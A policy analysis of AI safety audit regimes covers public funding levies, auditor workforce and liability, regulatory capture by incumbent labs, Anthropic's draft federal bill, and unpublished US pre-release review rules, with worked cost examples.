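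Public funding means entrants don't have to pay the auditor, and it suits work that involves national secrets. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared who does the auditing under nine sets of rules, including those for aviation safety and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Governments tended to do more of the auditing themselves where risks were severe, information was sensitive and a few companies dominated the industry. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, and that private auditors check governance and security. They think a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of public staff.

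The comparison describes what governments do without establishing what works best. Still, the division of labor would help entrants, because the public would pay for model testing, usually the most expensive part of an audit. The weakness, as CAISI's situation in 2026 illustrates, is that a developer that needed a government test before release would have to wait if the testing body lost its funding or director.

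### How the accounting board's levy works

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, gets most of its money from a levy on companies and on firms that trade securities. A company pays in proportion to its market value:

company's levy = total levy × (company's market value ÷ market value of all paying companies)

The law bases the fee on each company's average value over 12 months, according to the copy of the statute on CustomsMobile. Companies generally pay only if they are worth more than $75 million (PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*).

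The levy for 2026 is $306.0 million, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and securities firms pay the rest, according to *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Ho, 2026). If the paying companies are worth $60 trillion in total, and we ignore the separate rules for investment funds, a company worth $3 trillion would pay 5% of the $280.3 million, or about $14 million. A company worth $300 million would pay about $1,400.

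In the first round of bills, just under two-thirds of companies owed $1,000 or less, and the largest 1,000 paid 87% of the total, according to Euromoney.

The levy funds only the board. Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so a small company still bears the fixed cost of an audit. To solve that problem, an AI levy would also have to help pay for audits.

The board's experience also shows that industry funding doesn't protect a regulator from politics. The SEC must approve the budget and the levy each year, and for 2026 it approved a levy 18.4% smaller than the year before. SEC Chair Paul Atkins likened the fee to a tax on public companies, according to the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) notes that federal budget rules also require the board to hold back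 $20.6 million of its 2026 budget. An AI law could set a minimum levy so auditors would know how many staff they could afford.

### Taking the fixed cost off the entrant's bill

Suppose 15 developers each need an AAL-1 audit. Five spend $20 billion a year, five spend $500 million and five spend $20 million. At the middle estimate, each audit costs $1.3 million, including $0.24 million for the time of the developer's own staff. A fund covers everything except the staff time, paying $15.9 million for all 15 audits. It raises the money by charging each developer the same share of its annual spending, about 0.016%.

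| Annual spending | Cost if the developer pays for its audit | Levy | Levy plus staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1.3m (0.007% of spending) | $3.1m | $3.3m (0.02%) |
| $500 million | $1.3m (0.26%) | $77,000 | $0.32m (0.06%) |
| $20 million | $1.3m (6.5%) | $3,100 | $0.24m (1.2%) |

The small developer's cost falls by more than four-fifths. In the formula C = F + vS, its fixed cost F drops from $1.3 million to the $0.24 million of staff time, and the levy becomes part of v. The five largest developers pay 97% of the levy, but each pays only about $2 million more than its own audit would have cost. Adding the $10 million facility to the fund for one year would raise the small developer's levy by about $2,000.

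If the fund pays for every hour of an auditor's work, a developer has less reason to keep good records. The fund could cover a standard number of hours and charge the developer for any extra hours caused by missing records.

Market value would be a difficult basis for an AI levy. Such a levy would reach a lab like the hypothetical Cedar, which has no revenue but could be worth billions of dollars. However, many developers have no publicly traded shares, and nonprofits have no ownership shares to value. A large company's market value also reflects businesses unrelated to AI. Annual spending on AI would be a more practical basis.

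Thomas proposes collecting the money from companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. Under a 0.1% levy, a startup that rented $10 million of computing would pay $10,000. The levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models that run on American computers, and no single developer would have much influence over the fund. But university researchers and other harmless users would pay too, and the law would need to extend the levy to companies such as Google that use their own computers.

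Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler arrangement in July 2026. The leading labs would fund a testing body (Fortune, 2026), and the private sector would provide most of its hardware and technical talent (SiliconANGLE). Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The test could later become a condition of selling in the United States (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The arrangement would spare entrants the cost of testing, but a body that relied on a few labs' equipment and staff would be less independent than one with a compulsory levy and its own budget.

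### Will there be enough auditors?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. AISI had more than 100 technical staff, METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

The number needed depends on how many audits a law requires and how thorough they are. The middle estimates were 160 auditor-days for an AAL-1 audit and 800 for an AAL-2 audit. With 220 working days a year, these imply:

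| Audits per year | Full-time auditors for AAL-1 | Full-time auditors for AAL-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 44 |
| 200 | 145 | 730 |

The existing workforce could therefore handle a narrow law and might manage basic audits under a broad one, but it couldn't do 200 AAL-2 audits a year. Brundage and colleagues similarly expect broad coverage to be achievable only at the lower assurance levels.

The totals don't show shortages of particular skills. SecureBio assesses biological risks, Apollo Research focuses on deception, and Transluce specializes in studying the internal workings of models. An audit that covers all three subjects may need people from several organizations, and a delay at one can hold up the rest. Many of the experts also work for governments and may not be available to private clients. If every covered company wants its first Illinois audit in early 2028, there could be too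 few auditors at that time even if the yearly averages look sufficient.

Higher pay would attract more auditors but raise the price of audits. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for top AI engineers' pay. Doubling that to cover overheads gives about $9,100 per working day, compared with $4,000 in the middle estimate. If every auditor cost that much, the cost of an AAL-1 audit would rise from $1.3 million to about $2.1 million. Large developers could easily outbid small ones for auditors' time, so a fund should reserve some of that time for first-time clients.

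### Why auditors might avoid young or unusual clients

Assessors already choose their clients based partly on how risky a system seems and how much they expect to learn from it, so an entrant with an ordinary model may have to wait. Mandatory audits would bring in more commercial auditors, who would also consider the chance of a lawsuit.

An auditor will accept a client if

fee − cost of the work > q × L

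where q is the chance of having to pay damages and L is the amount. Suppose the fee is $640,000, the work costs $560,000 and L is $10 million. If q is 0.5% for an established developer, the expected loss is $50,000 and the auditor takes the job. If q is 2% for a startup, the expected loss is $200,000 and the auditor refuses, unless the startup pays at least $760,000.

The startup may be riskier for the auditor even if its model is no more dangerous. Its records are probably less complete, so the auditor could more easily miss something. If the startup goes bankrupt after an accident, the auditor may be the only company left that can pay the victims. These probabilities are invented, and nobody will have good data until mandatory audits begin.

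Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. This would lower q without protecting careless auditors. But victims might then have no one to compensate them, so lawmakers could combine the protection with a compensation fund or compulsory insurance for developers.

Licensing rules can have the same effect as lawsuits. If an auditor could lose its license whenever a model it approved later caused harm, it would prefer familiar designs from developers with long records. The licensing body should instead ask whether the auditor did competent work with the evidence available at the time. Rules that require many employees or years of audit experience would also exclude specialists who understand unusual models. Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of certification, with endorsements for particular specialties,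 so a small firm could qualify for the work it does best.

A fund that assigns auditors could require them to take a mix of clients and pay them more for difficult ones. In the example above, the fund would have to add at least $120,000 to the startup's audit fee, which would cost the 15 developers an average of $8,000 each. If no private auditor had the right skills, a public body such as AISI or CAISSI could do the audit, but CAISSI would need a much larger budget to do so regularly.

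## Can incumbents bend audit rules to their advantage?

Incumbents can bend audit rules, but the audit laws they supported in 2026 are weak evidence that they have. Those laws require audits only of the largest developers, so they add little to an entrant's costs. Incumbents have more to gain from choosing their own auditors, controlling what the auditors publish, and knowing government rules that entrants have never seen.

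### Two ways to profit from a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern economists call regulatory capture. A company affected by a rule will spend heavily to influence it, while each member of the public loses too little to fight back. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled US airline routes and had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938.

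In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a different strategy called raising rivals' costs. A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The standard example is coal mining. In a lawsuit that reached the US Supreme Court in 1965, a small mining company alleged that large ones had agreed with the miners' union to impose high wages on the whole industry. Large mines used more machinery, so they needed fewer workers per ton. Suppose the higher wages add $1 a ton to a large mine's costs and $3 to a small one's. If small mines then close and the price of coal rises by $2, the large mine earns $1 more on every ton.

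The strategy pays if the price rises by more than the company's own average cost. An AI developer might gain customers instead of charging more, and then the condition is

m × D > A

where D is the annual revenue that moves to the incumbent from weakened rivals, m is the profit margin on it, and A is the incumbent's own annual audit cost. If A is $6.1 million (the middle estimate for an AAL-2 audit) and the margin is 20%, the incumbent needs to win $30.5 million in sales. That is only 0.15% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, so the temptation is real. But the audit rule has to burden the rivals for any sales to move.

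### Who supported what

| Group | Position in 2026 | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported the Illinois law and "parts of" the FRONTIER Act | Similar rules across the country |
| Anthropic | Supported the Illinois law; circulated its own federal bill | Similar rules across the country, and protection from sudden government bans |
| TechNet, a coalition of technology executives | Objected to the audit requirement in Illinois | Fewer duties for its members |
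| Investors at a16z | Want thresholds based on revenue | More valuable startups |

In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit proposal in the FRONTIER Act, but OpenAI did not endorse the whole bill. It was the first time the company had supported a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

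In Illinois, TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The complaint is reasonable, since the law leaves "best practices" undefined, but it had little effect on the vote. The House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators opposed it.

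### Does supporting an audit law amount to capture?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has observed that incumbents often write the rules for AI. Lawmakers know little about the technology, so they seek advice from the companies they want to regulate. The resulting safety rules can also keep competitors out.

Raising rivals' costs is a poor explanation for the Illinois law. The law exempts small independent developers, and even a rival just above the revenue threshold would pay only about 0.26% of its revenue for a mid-priced AAL-1 audit. The FRONTIER Act also exempts developers with small AI budgets. If incumbents wanted to burden entrants, they would ask for a lower threshold or for an audit before every developer's first release.

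The companies have other reasons to support these laws. OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told Illinois senators that similar laws in three states could set a "de facto national direction of travel", which would spare OpenAI from following many different rules. A mild law may also head off a stricter one, such as a law requiring adequacy assessments, and the companies may sincerely want outside checks. Their support for the bill can't show which motive mattered most.

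Some of the people who warn about capture also have money at stake. Investors in startups gain from weak rules and don't bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. Suppose a startup worth $500 million can save $1.3 million by skipping an audit, but skipping it raises the chance of a $10 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The expected harm to society is $10 million. The owners can lose only the value of the company, so their expected loss is $0.5 million and their expected net gain is $0.8 million. Their opposition to an audit is therefore weak evidence of whether the audit is worthwhile.

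### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page text never mentions Anthropic (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026), but a company spokesperson confirmed the draft (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

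Anthropic's draft bill requires outside evaluations every 180 days. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but not need a license. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicts that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

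Cheap audits and a large supply of auditors would reduce an entrant's costs, but lax audits would remove much of the benefit of passing one. Suppose half of all little-known developers are careful. If a strict auditor passes 90% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones, a customer can be 90% sure that a developer with a pass is careful. If a lax auditor passes 99% of the careful ones and 80% of the careless ones, the customer can be only 55% sure, up from 50% before the audit. An incumbent can still point to its years of sales, but an entrant has little besides the audit to show customers.

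The draft would also make it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale that Illinois calls catastrophic. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that no other agency or official could suspend a model. A court order would initially last 45 days. States would lose their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reports and outside evaluation.

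Anthropic's proposal looks more like the regulatory capture Stigler described than an attempt to raise rivals' costs, because Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it proposed. Hashim thinks the company was mainly protecting itself from a government that had already targeted it.

The draft's compute threshold of 10^25 operations is low and could burden entrants. However, the draft has two tiers and a $500 million revenue test, and Rijo describes the evaluations as a duty for the biggest labs. A startup above the compute threshold would therefore probably have some duties but not need an evaluator.

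Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### Who controls what auditors publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take trade secrets to rivals.

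*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's position in some talks seemed to have changed by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but doesn't approve whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

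Anthropic's rule for new firms could make the shortage of auditors worse. A new audit firm needs to show that it is independent, which is hard if its client has to approve its reports.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, because a rival could save years of work by learning how a leading model was trained. Disclosing the auditor's own methods, by contrast, helps entrants, who can prepare the right evidence if a report explains what the auditor accepted. The FDA's published guidance seems to have helped medical device makers in this way. Companies and evaluators should therefore negotiate the confidentiality of the model separately from that of the audit.

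One proposal to prevent leaks would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at the same time. Suppose ten teams can do this work and five incumbents each keep two of them all year. An entrant would have no team to hire, however much it could pay. This would raise rivals' costs even without a law. The restriction would do less damage if it applied to individual evaluators, so that their employer could send other staff to the entrant.

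Developers can also choose who examines them. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute in September, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choices but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI chose respected assessors, but other developers with the same freedom could pick lenient ones.

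*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a developer that sells AI to a business and decides how open to be with auditors and how much effort to put into safety. Regulators can punish the developer only if someone finds evidence. In the model, the developer meets only the minimum standard of openness it needs to make the sale. In the paper's numerical example, the chance of harm is 60% without any safety effort.

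| Situation | Safety effort | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hard for the customer to switch suppliers, no independent audit rights | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easier to switch, no independent audit rights | 0.33 | 27% |
| Easier to switch, with independent audit rights | 0.60 | 0% |

These numbers are illustrative, and the model has only one developer, so it can't show effects on competition. In the model, strong enough audit rights work even if customers are locked in, because the auditor doesn't depend on the developer for access. Making it easier for customers to switch suppliers would also help entrants directly.

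### Unwritten federal rules

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 says it doesn't create a licensing requirement for AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos and Fable, which Anthropic restored on July 1. On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got approval for a wide release on July 8.

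In August the government completed its "voluntary framework" for reviewing models before release and decided not to publish it. Officials briefed a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. Developers can hand over a model up to 30 days before its release. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk. It doesn't clearly define either term, according to a person familiar with the briefing cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

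Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the website Lawfare. The full argument is in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could safely treat a government request as optional, and that because the rules are secret, officials could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The center is a liberal think tank and a harsh critic of the administration, but Thierer, writing from the free-market side, also calls the system "de facto licensing".

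Secret rules could hurt entrants in two ways. Semafor reports that companies officials didn't brief may know too little about a review to volunteer for one. Customers may also prefer models that have been reviewed. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its AI framework, arguing that secrecy could entrench the most powerful developers (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

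However, the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, so developers trying to catch up with those models face fewer obstacles. The test questions also need to stay private, but the government could publish which models need a review, how long it takes and how to appeal without revealing them.

The June episode is the best evidence against the simple story that incumbents have captured the government, since the first company to lose models was one of the largest. Unwritten rules seem to favor whoever is on good terms with officials at the time, and Anthropic had been in a legal fight with the Defense Department since February. Still, an incumbent can survive a dispute more easily than an entrant can. Anthropic could sell its other models during the 19 days that these two were unavailable, but an entrant with only one model would have had nothing to sell.

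Government testers may also be losing their independence. Officials at CAISSI, the federal testing center, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If political staff can influence test results, developers have more reason to spend money on lobbyists rather than safety.

### Safeguards that others have tried

Entrants and independent experts need seats on the bodies that write audit standards. Burnat and Davidson cite research warning that Europe relies on standards bodies that AI vendors influence, and other research suggesting that civil society groups can guard against capture. In American accounting, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows only two of the oversight board's five members to be current or former certified public accountants, so the profession cannot hold a majority. Accounting firms still lobby the board's overseers.

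A seat on a standards body is of little use to a company that can't spare anyone to fill it. Half of one expert's time might cost $230,000 a year, including overheads. That is more than 1% of a $20 million budget and about 0.001% of a $20 billion one. Influencing the rules therefore has a fixed cost, as an audit does, so a standards body should pay small developers and nonprofits to take part.

Publishing methods has the best record of helping newcomers, judging by the FDA's guidance and the UK's financial sandbox. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or disprove in a public report. Entrants could learn from these reports which claims an evaluator will test. Apollo Research is an evaluator, so it has an interest in how much evaluation the rules require. Standards bodies shouldn't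 let auditors write the rules alone either.

Limits on changing jobs are harder to get right. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an accounting firm can't audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. The rule doesn't cover people who move from the oversight board to an accounting firm. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 after it hired a former employee of the board and used leaked information about which of its audits the board planned to inspect. AI auditors will need limits on both kinds of move, but only a few hundred people do this work full-time, and a two-year ban on joining any AI company could deter many of them from becoming auditors. A one-year ban on joining a developer they have audited would remove the most obvious conflict and deter fewer people.

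Regular reviews can also reveal whether a rule is keeping companies out. The SEC's staff and GAO have reviewed what Sarbanes-Oxley audits cost, though not on a fixed schedule. American agencies must review rules that significantly affect small businesses, but they have ten years to do it. An AI audit law would need a review at least every two years, by a body that neither licenses auditors nor collects fees from developers. That body should compare how long first-time clients and incumbents wait for an auditor, and interview startups that gave up on a model.
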